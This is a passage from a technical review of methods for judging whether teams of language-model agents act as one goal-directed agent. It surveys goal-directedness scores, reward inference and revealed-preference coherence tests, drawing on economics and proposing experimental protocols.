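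The agent-level model is also flexible enough to fit almost anything. For any five pollution levels, setting α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q) reproduces them exactly. Even if a country's pollution followed an arbitrary but predictable formula, a sufficiently good network could fit it. A stricter test would have the network calculate each country's α from only that country's citizens, and would check whether the country responds to other countries' pollution as its supposed utility predicts.

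The random dictator result is not good evidence against agency either. Once a dictator is chosen, the country acts exactly as an agent with that citizen's utility. The model does badly because the random choice of dictator can't be predicted.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) raises a more basic problem. It interprets a system by giving it an imagined environment, which represents its beliefs, and a success signal, which represents its goal. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The paper shows that every system has a permissible interpretation and that most have many. For example, an interpretation in which success is impossible is permissible for any system, because all behaviour is then optimal.

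They also prove that a behaviour is the only optimal one under some interpretation if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic system, one such interpretation is that the system believes it will lose all chance of success unless it acts exactly as it does. By this criterion, the rock also has a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by the same researchers, questions Orseau and colleagues' proposal that agents can be distinguished from non-agents in principle.

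It can also be hard to infer a system's beliefs from its behavior without knowing its goals, and vice versa. In one example, a system has a 90% chance of succeeding immediately and entering environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y, where it can succeed only by choosing action B. It can't tell which environment it is in. If it needs to succeed only once, it should always choose B, because its choice matters only in Y. An observer who didn't know that the system needed only one success might conclude that it was sure it was in Y.

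*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) sets a more demanding standard. An interpretation must assign a belief to each of the system's internal states. Those beliefs must change by Bayes' rule as inputs arrive, and every action must be optimal given the current belief. These requirements rule out many interpretations, although the attributed beliefs can still be about a world that doesn't exist. They also rule out systems that reason only approximately, probably including every team of language models.

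The best reply to McGregor and colleagues is that a contrived goal doesn't shorten the description of the group's behavior. If the goal is to make exactly the 200 four-way choices that the group made, writing it down takes 400 bits, compared with 200 bits for the agent-level model in the earlier example. Such a goal also gives no predictions for situations that aren't in the log. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework cannot yet determine which interpretations are better, and they suspect that the answer involves limits on reasoning. Their theorem shows that finding some goal that fits is worthless as evidence, but a short goal that the investigator chose in advance could still provide evidence.

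### A test on a team of language models

Jørgensen and colleagues leave teams of language models to future work, but the guessing game would suit a first test. The agent-level model is that the group is trying to make its sum equal the target. An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the quantity to predict, such as the group's next sum. Every model has to give a probability to each possible sum.
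2. Write down a few candidate goals before looking at the data, such as hitting the target or keeping the sum steady.
3. Build the component-level model by querying each agent repeatedly with its real prompt and history, then combining the answers into probabilities for the sum.
4. Add a model that uses only the frequencies of past sums, and another in which a single member makes all the adjustments.
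5. Score every model in bits per round on new games, and report how many queries and fitted parameters each one used.
6. Change the rules of the game and score the same models again without refitting them.

The rule change has to distinguish a group goal from ten individual ones. If the experimenter announced that "too high" now means "too low", that would not distinguish them, because a group with a goal and ten agents searching separately should both reverse their adjustments.

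The earlier test of secretly changing one agent's guess works better. If the experimenter fixes one guess at 40 and the target is 203, nine identical searchers will get stuck between sums of 202 and 211, but a group working as one agent should still reach 203. The agent-level model predicts the final sum of 203 without any new measurements. A component-level model fitted to ordinary games may not predict it, because the agents' histories will differ from those it was fitted to.

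Querying the agents again in the new condition would let the component-level model match the agent-level model's accuracy. The case for the agent-level model then depends on whether the queries it saves justify any loss of accuracy. If it needs 3.2 bits per round and no queries, while the component-level model needs 3.0 bits and 1,000 queries, treating the group as one agent is worthwhile. At 6 bits per round, it would not be. The investigator should also report every candidate goal that comes within a few bits of the best, because a close second means that the data don't clearly identify the group's goal.

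## Scoring how goal-directed a group is

A goal-directedness score measures how much better behaviour is predicted by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice. It is narrower than a comparison of whole models because it doesn't require a rival account of how the members work. Researchers built these scores for single agents, and nobody appears to have applied one to a group of AI agents. Jørgensen and colleagues note that earlier formal definitions of agency don't cover collective agents.

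### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a known utility function, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Together these policies model agents of every level of skill.
2. Pick the one that best predicts the agent's actual decisions.
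3. Subtract the score that uniformly random choice would get on the same decisions.

For a decision d among n options, made after observing s,

MEG = max_q E[ log₂ q(d|s) − log₂(1/n) ],

where q ranges over the policies from step 1. If there are several decisions, their terms add up. For a single decision, q(d|s) is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the expected utility of option d and β is how reliably the agent picks better options.

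Suppose an agent earns 1 point for one of two actions and nothing for the other, and picks the rewarded action 90% of the time. The best-fitting model has β = ln 9, so it also picks that action 90% of the time. The average log-probability it gives the agent's actions is −0.469 bits. Random choice would give −1 bit, so the agent scores the difference, 0.531 bits. An agent that always picks the rewarded action scores 1 bit.

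Doubling the reward does not change the score, because β halves. An agent that picks the rewarded action only 10% of the time also scores 0.531 bits, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on such scores if avoiding a goal should not count as pursuing it. An agent scores zero if it cannot affect its utility or if the utility is constant.

If the utility function is unknown, the researcher picks a target variable instead, such as whether the agent earns the point. The score is then the highest MEG that any utility function of that variable achieves. For larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function, and training adjusts it to raise the score.

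MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on an agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. They made the goal easier to reach by widening it from one square to four. The scores are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-utility score mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well by accident. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its path better. The search is also imperfect. In the first row, the best unknown-utility score must be at least 37.8 if the network can represent the true reward, but training found only 34.3.

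When the agent instead moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 26.1 with an unknown utility but only 2.4 for the true reward. A likely reason is that in MEG's models, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas random moves are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. Language models may also make serious mistakes as often as minor ones, in which case MEG would understate how goal-directed they are.

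The choice of target matters even more. Suppose an agent plays high 90% of the time, regardless of which action earns the point. It scores zero if the target is earning the point, but 0.531 bits if the target is its own move. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the target is its own actions, so the target has to exclude them. For a team of language models, the target has to exclude the messages the team writes.

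### Scoring a pair

Two agents, A and B, see a signal that is red or green with equal probability, and they earn a point when they make opposite moves. On red, A plays high and B plays low, and on green they swap.

Treated as one decision-maker, the pair has four options. The most random policy that always earns the point gives each of the two opposite combinations a probability of 1/2. Random choice gives each combination 1/4. The pair therefore scores log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit.

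With B's rule held fixed, A alone scores 1 bit, because only one of its two moves earns the point on each signal and A always makes that move. B also scores 1 bit, so the members' scores add up to 2 bits, twice the pair's score.

The goal of making opposite moves doesn't determine which agent plays high. The joint model can't predict this better than chance, which lowers its score by one bit. When the investigator scores A alone, B's rule is part of A's surroundings and determines which agent plays high. Likewise, A's rule determines this when the investigator scores B alone.

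The pair's score of 1 bit also depends on treating the two moves as a single choice. MEG's definition allows several simultaneous decisions, and the pair gets 2 bits if the moves are scored that way. Agents that randomise separately can't guarantee opposite moves, so every policy that always earns the point is deterministic. There are four such policies, and because none is more random than the others, step 2 picks whichever one fits the pair's behaviour. The members' scores now add up to the group's, but only because the definition lets the investigator choose among these policies after seeing the data.

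Nor can the members' scores be worked out from the group's:

| Behaviour | A (bits) | B (bits) | Pair as one decision-maker (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the signal to opposite moves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A flips a coin; B sees the result and does the opposite | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both flip coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, A scores zero because B makes sure of the point whatever A does.

The gap grows in larger groups. Suppose nine agents in the guessing game are stuck on 20 while the tenth has searched for the right guess and settled on 23, so the sum is always 203. Random guessing hits 203 about once in 194 rounds, so the group scores about log₂194 = 7.6 bits per round. Given the other nine guesses, only one of an agent's 51 options makes the sum right, so each agent scores log₂51 = 5.67 bits, whether it searched or was stuck. The ten individual scores add up to 56.7 bits.

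These scores therefore can't show where a goal lies. The red and green pair would get identical scores if both agents wanted the point, if an outside controller dictated their moves, or if each agent followed a fixed lookup table. Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation would provide more evidence. If an experimenter reversed B's rule and A switched too, A would probably be responding to the reward, though a controller might have intervened.

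To apply MEG to a real team, the investigator must also be able to run other policies in the same environment to find out what utility they would achieve, so a log of the team's behavior is not enough.

### Separating effort from ability

A low score may mean that an agent is incapable of reaching a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how much of its ability a model uses:

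GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its ability − random result).

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a tool that measures heights with about 10% noise, so repeated measurements give a better estimate. They test the model's measuring ability separately by asking it to estimate the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights.

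With four blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, a random tower averages 15 cm and a perfect one 17 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random out of the 1.8 cm its measuring ability allows, so its GD is 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

In early 2025 tests on this task and three others, most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Longer transcripts did not explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order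 on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait.

Scoring a team requires a definition of its ability, and there are two reasonable ones. Suppose a team's towers also average 16.2 cm. The first definition uses the ability of the team's best measurer working alone. If that member is accurate enough for towers averaging 16.8 cm, the team scores 0.67. The second uses the whole team's performance on a measuring test. If the members argue and accept the first reading, the team's ability may come out at 16.2 cm and its score at 1. Poor coordination therefore counts as a lack of goal-directedness under the first definition and as a lack of ability under the second. An investigator interested in collective agency should probably report both scores, since the difference between them shows how much the team loses by working together.

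The method also assumes that the model can combine the subtasks, and that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. The second assumption could easily fail for teams if members work harder once others depend on them.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, and used them to recover the model's rough map of its own position and the goal's. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Comparing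 the two helps to distinguish a model with an inaccurate map from one pursuing a different goal. A team has no single network to probe, so an investigator would first have to decide which agent's map counts as the team's.

### Detecting goals from training

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways a policy could have arisen. Either the policy is drawn at random, or a reward function is drawn at random and a nearly optimal policy is found for it. A more demanding version of the second procedure puts reward in only a few places, so a good policy has to plan ahead. The score is the observed policy's probability under the more goal-directed procedure divided by its probability under the less goal-directed one.

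Those probabilities are hard to calculate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which procedure produced a policy. If both procedures are equally common in the training data and the classifier assigns 80% probability to the goal-directed one, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In 10,000 random decision problems with ten states each, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put. Policies scored higher when they stayed put less often.

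The researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving feedback on one random token (a word or piece of a word), ten tokens or every token in each answer. A classifier could distinguish the three kinds of model by their internal activity, even on a second set of problems. But the classifier detects how a model was trained, and feedback on one random token, though sparse, doesn't obviously reward planning ahead, so the result is weak evidence about goals.

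A team version would need many teams whose members were trained together, some on sparse shared rewards and others on dense rewards. Most teams of language models are just prompted copies of an existing model, so there is no team training to detect.

### Inferring rewards from group behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would make observed behaviour optimal, but many rewards usually fit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward, which fits any behaviour by an agent or a group. MEG avoids this problem by giving constant utilities a score of zero, but that doesn't help to choose between two goals that both predict the behaviour well.

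Groups add a further ambiguity. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates it with two hunters who each choose to hunt stag or hare. An observer sees both hunt stag. If neither could gain by switching alone, the observer learns only that each hunter gets at least as many points from stag as from hare when the other hunts stag. Their points when the other hunts hare could be anything. In one set of payoffs that fits, hunting stag is best whatever the other does. In another, a hunter who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag gets 2 points and the partner gets −1.

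To fix this, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that agents choose somewhat randomly, so that how often they pick an option reveals how much they prefer it. They say this makes the equilibrium unique, but in games like this one, that requires a lot of randomness. Hunters who almost always choose their best response can still settle on either both hunting stag or both hunting hare.

Varying the partners also helps. Let x be a hunter's gain from choosing stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and y the same gain when the partner hunts hare. Assume that each extra point of expected gain multiplies the odds of choosing stag by e. If the hunter chooses stag 90% of the time with a partner who also does so 90% of the time, then 0.9x + 0.1y = ln 9 = 2.20, which is one equation with two unknowns. Suppose the hunter chooses stag half the time with a second partner who does the same. Then 0.5x + 0.5y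 = 0, so x = 2.75 and y = −2.75, which means this hunter wants to match its partner.

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove a more general result. In their model, an agent in a group of n receives its own reward plus λ/(n − 1) times the sum of the others' rewards, where λ is its level of altruism. Observing one group leaves these rewards ambiguous, but observing every agent in two sufficiently different groups can identify them up to a constant. They tested their inference methods on simulated agents in random games and in a cooking game. Reward inference has therefore been used on artificial groups, but to find the members' rewards rather than a goal of the group.

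If every λ equals n − 1, all the agents maximise the same total. This doesn't show that they act as a single agent, because two players with the same payoff can get stuck on the worse of two outcomes, as in Jørgensen and colleagues' example.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They first argue that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior is consistent with all three. They also argue that Dennett's intentional stance, on which maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is based, treats goals as useful descriptions. A score based on this stance would then measure only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the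 system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers that read the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. This evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, the choice of classifier might explain the result. Arghal and colleagues did recover goal locations, but from a network's activity rather than its weights.

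The best reply is that the score does measure a relation, but this doesn't make it subjective. Two investigators who agree on the decisions, the target and the utility function will both get 0.531 bits for the agent that picks the rewarded action 90% of the time. The level of detail is also partly an empirical matter, because the three goals predict different behaviour if we swap the cheese for bread or feed the mouse first. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* goes further in its abstract, proposing interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using the scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

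Their argument is stronger for groups. When two mice look for the same cheese, each one's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that modelling this is computationally intractable. An investigator can avoid the regress by holding one mouse's behaviour fixed, as in the scores for A and B, but this changes what the score means. The red and green pair gets 1 bit when scored as a single four-way choice and 2 bits when scored as two simultaneous decisions, and a longer log would not change either number. Investigators who report a group's score therefore need to state who they assume is deciding and what they held fixed.

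## Testing whether a group's choices are coherent

Coherence tests check whether any single set of preferences and beliefs could explain all the group's choices. Unlike goal-directedness scores, they do not need the investigator to supply a goal. Failing a test is evidence against treating the group as one agent with fixed preferences. A pass is harder to interpret, because groups can pass for reasons unrelated to whether they act as one agent.

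### Ranking the options

The simplest requirement is transitivity: a chooser that prefers plan X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z. A group can violate it even when no member does. Suppose three agents rank the plans XYZ, YZX and ZXY, and vote on each pair. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections.

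Groups of language models often choose differently when asked the same question twice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that such variation is not irrational by itself, so a test of coherence has to allow for noise. One such test is strong stochastic transitivity. If a group picks X over Y and Y over Z, each at least half the time, it should pick X over Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Any chooser that has one score for each option and adds the same kind of random noise to every score meets this condition.

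If the three agents take turns at random instead of voting, the group picks X over Y two-thirds of the time and Y over Z two-thirds of the time, but X over Z only one-third of the time. A single ranking with random noise cannot produce these frequencies in the long run.

### Choices from budgets

An investigator learns more from a purchase than from a choice between two options, because the buyer has passed over every other bundle it could afford. Suppose a team has 5 credits to spend on computing time and human review. When a unit of computing costs 1 credit and a unit of review costs 2, the team buys 1 unit of computing and 2 of review, written (1, 2). When the prices are swapped, it buys (2, 1). It spends all 5 credits each time, although the other bundle would have cost only 4. The first purchase implies that the team prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1), and the second implies the opposite.

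The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictory choices. A buyer reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y if it buys x when y costs no more. If it reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z, it also indirectly reveals a preference for x over z, and longer chains work the same way. GARP requires that a buyer that reveals a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain, never buys y when x is strictly cheaper. Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good explains all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that if a record of choices satisfies GARP, no further test of the same data can reject it as irrational.

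Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly a record fails. A bundle counts as passed over only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. The team's other bundle cost 4 of the 5 credits spent, so the contradiction disappears at e = 0.8, which is the team's index. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) calls this index the most common measure of how close choices come to perfect rationality.

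The index can miss a failure when two bundles cost the same. Suppose a team spends 2 credits on (0, 2) when both prices are 1, and 4 credits on (2, 0) when the prices are 2 and 1. Both bundles cost 2 credits at the first prices, but at the second prices (0, 2) costs only 2 of the 4 credits spent. These choices violate GARP, but any e below 1 removes the first comparison, so the index is still 1. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random avoids such ties.

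Two consistent members can produce the original contradiction by taking turns. For example, A might always spend a fifth of the budget on computing and the rest on review, while B always spends four fifths on computing and the rest on review.

| Who decides | Bought at prices (1, 2) | Bought at prices (2, 1) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | (1, 2) | (0.5, 4) | 1 |
| B both times | (4, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 1 |
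| A first, then B | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 0.8 |
| B first, then A | (4, 0.5) | (0.5, 4) | 1 |
| Each spends half the budget | (2.5, 1.25) | (1.25, 2.5) | 1 |

Only one of the three arrangements with two deciders fails the test. If B decides when computing is cheap and A decides when review is cheap, the team looks like one agent that favors whichever good is cheap. If A and B split the budget equally, the team looks like one agent that always spends half on each good.

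### Plans and probabilities

A group is consistent over time if it keeps to its plans when nothing new has happened. Suppose two members share every reward, and the group chooses the reward with the higher average value to them. Each day of delay makes a reward worth 10% less to the patient member and 50% less to the impatient one. The group prefers 12 points in eleven days to 10 points in ten days, because the average values are 1.89 and 1.75. Ten days later, the choice is between 12 points tomorrow and 10 points now. The average values are now 8.4 and 10, so the group takes the 10. The group has reversed its preference, even though the patient member preferred the 12 points both times and the impatient member preferred the 10.

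Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that when members differ at all in how they value the future, every efficient way of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time unless one member dictates. The result applies to groups that weigh delays the same way on every date. A group could avoid it by keeping the weights it used on the first day, but in an example with one patient and one impatient member, the patient member's valuation would count 357 times as much as the other's by day ten, making that member close to a dictator.

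In Jackson and Yariv's lab experiments, fewer than 2% of the people acting as planners for a group were consistent over time. IGC (2024), a brief from the International Growth Centre, reports a field experiment in which 425 health workers in Pakistan spread tasks over three weeks. Randomly formed groups were less consistent over time than individuals. Inconsistency over time is therefore weak evidence that a group is disorganised, but it still counts against describing the group as one agent with stable preferences.

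Bruno de Finetti devised a separate test for beliefs. A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can use it to build a Dutch book, a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose one member of a team gives a program a 60% chance of passing its tests, and another gives it a 50% chance of failing. Each member's own probabilities may add up to 100%, but if the team reports one answer from each, the two add up to 110%. A team that trades on these numbers would pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the program passes and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it fails. It pays 1.10 and always gets back 1. Andrews proposes measuring incoherence by the largest guaranteed loss per unit staked, which here is 0.05 (a loss of 0.10 on two tickets with a stake of 1 each).

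A team could pass the tests for preferences and for probabilities without connecting the two. For instance, one agent might make forecasts while another places bets without reading them. Andrews describes a test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito for whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain a chooser's investments.

### Do households act as one decision-maker?

Economists have long tested households this way. The unitary model treats a household as one decision-maker. The collective model gives each member their own consistent preferences and assumes only that the result is efficient, meaning that no other use of the money would make one member better off without making another worse off.

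Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations*, tested the unitary and collective models on Canadian household surveys. The unitary model treats a household as one decision-maker. If it buys both tea and coffee, a rise in the price of tea should affect its coffee purchases as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee affects its tea purchases, once it is compensated for the lost purchasing power. The collective model assumes only that a couple's choices are efficient, which lets these effects depart from symmetry in a restricted way. They rejected the unitary model for couples but not for people living alone, and did not reject the collective model for couples. Because the test assumed a particular formula for preferences, a wrong formula could also have caused the rejection.

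Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, avoided such formulas by checking GARP directly. They used a Russian survey of each household's spending on 21 goods, from bread to rent, in eight rounds between 1994 and 2003. All 108 single people passed, but 31 of the 148 couples (21%) failed. Every couple was compatible with the collective model, and also with what Cherchye and colleagues call situation-dependent dictatorship, in which one member controls the whole budget in some rounds and the other controls it in the rest, as when A and B take turns.

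That last result means very little. When Cherchye and colleagues generated random purchases on the same budgets, GARP rejected only 12.6% of the random couples, and the turn-taking model rejected 0.05%. The failures are more informative than the passes, because only about 19 of the 148 couples would have failed GARP by spending at random, whereas 31 actually failed. Many of those failures probably had a systematic cause, such as shifts in power within the couple or changing needs.

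Cherchye and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which power could shift only at the point where a couple's record first broke GARP. Every couple again fitted the turn-taking model. But any record that splits into two consistent stretches passes this test automatically, because a different member can be treated as in charge of each stretch.

Cherchye and colleagues also note that the general collective model can be rejected only with at least three goods and three observations. In a related working paper, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2008) show that two observations can be enough if the investigator knows some of what each member consumed. That should help with testing AI teams, whose logs can show which agent used what.

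Another test is whether a household's spending changes when a different member receives the money. If the household is one decision-maker, its spending should depend only on its total income, which economists call income pooling. In the late 1970s, the United Kingdom moved a child allowance from fathers' pay to mothers. Spending then shifted from men's clothing towards women's and children's clothing, with no similar shift among married couples without children.

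Results from randomised experiments are more mixed. In *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Conditional Cash Transfers on Household Expenditures* (2016), Armand, Attanasio and colleagues studied a programme in Macedonia that paid poor families whose children attended secondary school. The programme paid the mother in half of the 84 municipalities and the head of the household, usually the father, in the other half. Paying mothers raised the share of spending on food by 4 to 5%.

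Almås, Somville and Vandewalle (2020), in *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Transfers*, gave weekly unconditional payments to a randomly chosen man or woman in each of 531 Indian households. They found that the recipient's gender made little difference to overall spending, saving or nutrition. But female recipients gained more say in decisions, and their households spent more on goods such as saris and hair oil. An investigator who looked only at broad categories would have concluded that these households pooled their income.

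A finding of no difference can also mean that one person controls all the money. Armand and colleagues describe a Moroccan programme that was supposed to pay some mothers and some fathers, but husbands took the payments.

### Making the test hard enough

In the computing-and-review example, a chooser that randomly splits its 5 credits once at each pair of prices has an 89% chance of passing the test. It contradicts itself only if it spends less than a third of its credits on computing when computing is cheap and less than a third on review when review is cheap, which has a probability of 1/9. If it makes ten random choices at each pair of prices, its chance of passing falls to about 3%.

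Repeating the choices also makes it easier to detect members taking turns deciding. If A and B flip a coin before each choice to decide who makes it, they pass the test 75% of the time with one choice at each pair of prices, but only 0.2% of the time with ten. A single agent with noisy preferences will also fail more often as choices are repeated, so the investigator needs to know how often such an agent would fail under the same conditions.

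Later budgets can also depend on earlier choices, which makes contradictions easier to detect. Hammond and Traub (2012) tested 41 students this way in *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*, and only 49% satisfied GARP exactly. Consistency in one setting may not carry over to another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) found no correlation between people's consistency in risky choices and their consistency in food shopping.

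### Results for single language models

Tests of single models have given mixed results. According to Andrews, an early study found average efficiencies above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than for people in similar experiments, but it used only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews also cites a 2025 finding that giving a model a role such as "economist" made it violate GARP much more often, which matters for teams because they often assign roles. In another 2025 study that Andrews reviews, models gave contradictory probabilities for logically related events even when they reasoned at length.

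*Incoherent Values?* (2026) challenges earlier work that found that language models have coherent preferences and that larger models are more coherent. It varied one property of each statement in seven steps and checked whether a model's preferences changed accordingly. Models were less coherent than the earlier work suggested, and reasoning affected coherence more than model size did.

Chawla and colleagues asked whether a single model can behave like a committee. They had seven models choose repeatedly between jokes, between options in moral dilemmas, and between pairs of cities or isotopes with a factual order. In the dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Noise around one ranking could not explain the models' choices, even when the wording and order of the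 options were fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better. Chawla and colleagues call this view of a model a "parliament of thoughts".

The mixture does not explain why Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas failed the test for a single ranking, because the fitted mixture itself collapsed to one ranking. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order, so extra rankings can reflect systematic mistakes as well as competing values. Still, a team built from such models could fail a coherence test because of its members rather than how they combine their choices.

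### A test for a team

No study appears to have tested whether the choices of a team of language models fit one set of preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) studies groups that report through a representative agent, but it gives them questions with correct answers.

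The closest work is on single models that choose on behalf of a group. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), three models were given members' stated preferences and picked an outcome in cases where two rules for combining those preferences disagreed. With no rule specified, GPT's choices matched one of the rules 95.5% of the time in the first experiment and 55.6% in the second. When told which rule to use, all three models picked the right winner in all 1,500 trials. A team whose chair is free to choose the rule could therefore make contradictory choices even if its members are consistent.

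An experiment on a team could follow the one that Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock (2011) designed for people, in which pairs had to agree on how to spend a joint budget on wine, orange juice and M&Ms. Three goods are enough to make the collective model testable. The investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Give the members conflicting preferences, and record what each one buys alone.
2. Draw at least 30 budgets with random prices, and restart the team from the same saved state before each choice, so that earlier purchases don't change its needs.
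3. Repeat each budget ten times, and report how often the team fails to agree on a valid purchase.
4. Change the order in which the members speak.
5. Give the credits to a different member while keeping the total the same, as in the tests of income pooling.
6. Replace the members one at a time with agents that have different preferences.
7. Ask the team for the probabilities of related events, and have it plan purchases ahead and choose again when the date arrives.
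8. Run the same tests on single copies of the model, on random choosers and on simulated teams whose members take turns.

The reordering and replacement steps help identify why a team passes. If A dominates the team in the earlier example, the team's record is as coherent as A's own. Replacing B with a copy of A then changes nothing, while replacing A with a copy of B changes the purchase at prices (1, 2) from (1, 2) to (4, 0.5). In a team that splits its budget equally, either replacement changes the purchase. If a member dominates only because it speaks first, letting the other member speak first will change the purchases.

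Identical members are harder to detect because their choices look coherent under almost any procedure. Ten consistent copies of one agent will pass the test whether they vote, take turns or ignore one another, and replacing one copy with another reveals nothing. The members therefore need conflicting preferences from the start. If the team's purchases then stay coherent and barely change as members come and go, the investigator should look for whatever carries the preferences from one set of members to the next, such as a shared file or a line in the prompt. Editing that text would show whether the team's preferences depend on it.

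## Whether a high emergence score shows collective agency

Emergence scores measure something other than agency, so anyone who treats a high score as a sign of collective agency needs an argument connecting the two. Coherence tests and goal-directedness scores test for agency directly.

### The case for a link

Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They don't equate synergy with agency or with thought. But an advocate could build on their criterion as follows:

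1. A group that acts as one agent has to use what its members know, including facts scattered among them.
2. If the right action depends on several members' facts at once, the members jointly carry information about it that none of them carries alone, which is synergy.
3. A group with a lot of synergy about its own success is therefore probably acting as one agent.

Suppose a team should release a program only if the version that A tested is the version that B approved. If there are two equally likely versions, neither agent's knowledge alone helps determine whether to release. A team that reliably gets this right must be combining what A and B know.

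Specialisation gives the argument some support. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AI agents may become more efficient by specialising, specialists have to coordinate, and group agency may easily emerge from that coordination. Its example of a group agent is a fully automated corporation. Specialists also know different things, and Riedl and Rosas think synergy requires differences between the parts.

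Evidence also comes from inside single language models. Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on attention heads, the components that move information between words. Disabling the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did. Networks with random, untrained weights had no core of synergistic heads. So synergy seems to contribute to performance in a kind of system that many people already treat as an agent.

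Even so, step 3 doesn't follow. Steps 1 and 2 would show that agents need synergy, but they would not rule out synergy without an agent. Step 1 also relies on an ambiguity, since "acting as one" could mean either of two kinds of integration. Riedl and Rosas distinguish integration as cooperation, where parts contribute different pieces (synergy), from integration as oneness, where all the parts carry the same information (redundancy).

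### High scores without goals

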